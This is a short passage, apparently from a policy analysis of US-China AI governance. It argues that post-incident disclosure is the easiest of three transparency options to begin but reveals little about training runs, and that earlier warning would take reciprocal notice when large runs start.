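Disclosure after an incident is the most likely of the three to begin, because it requires no new duty to report training runs and both governments have already endorsed the channel. It would also reveal the least about training. A developer in Wuhan could train a model on 20,000 Huawei chips without causing an incident, and Washington would not be told. To learn of such a run before any incident, Washington would need at least a notice that a large run had begun, and it would have to give Beijing the same notice about American companies.
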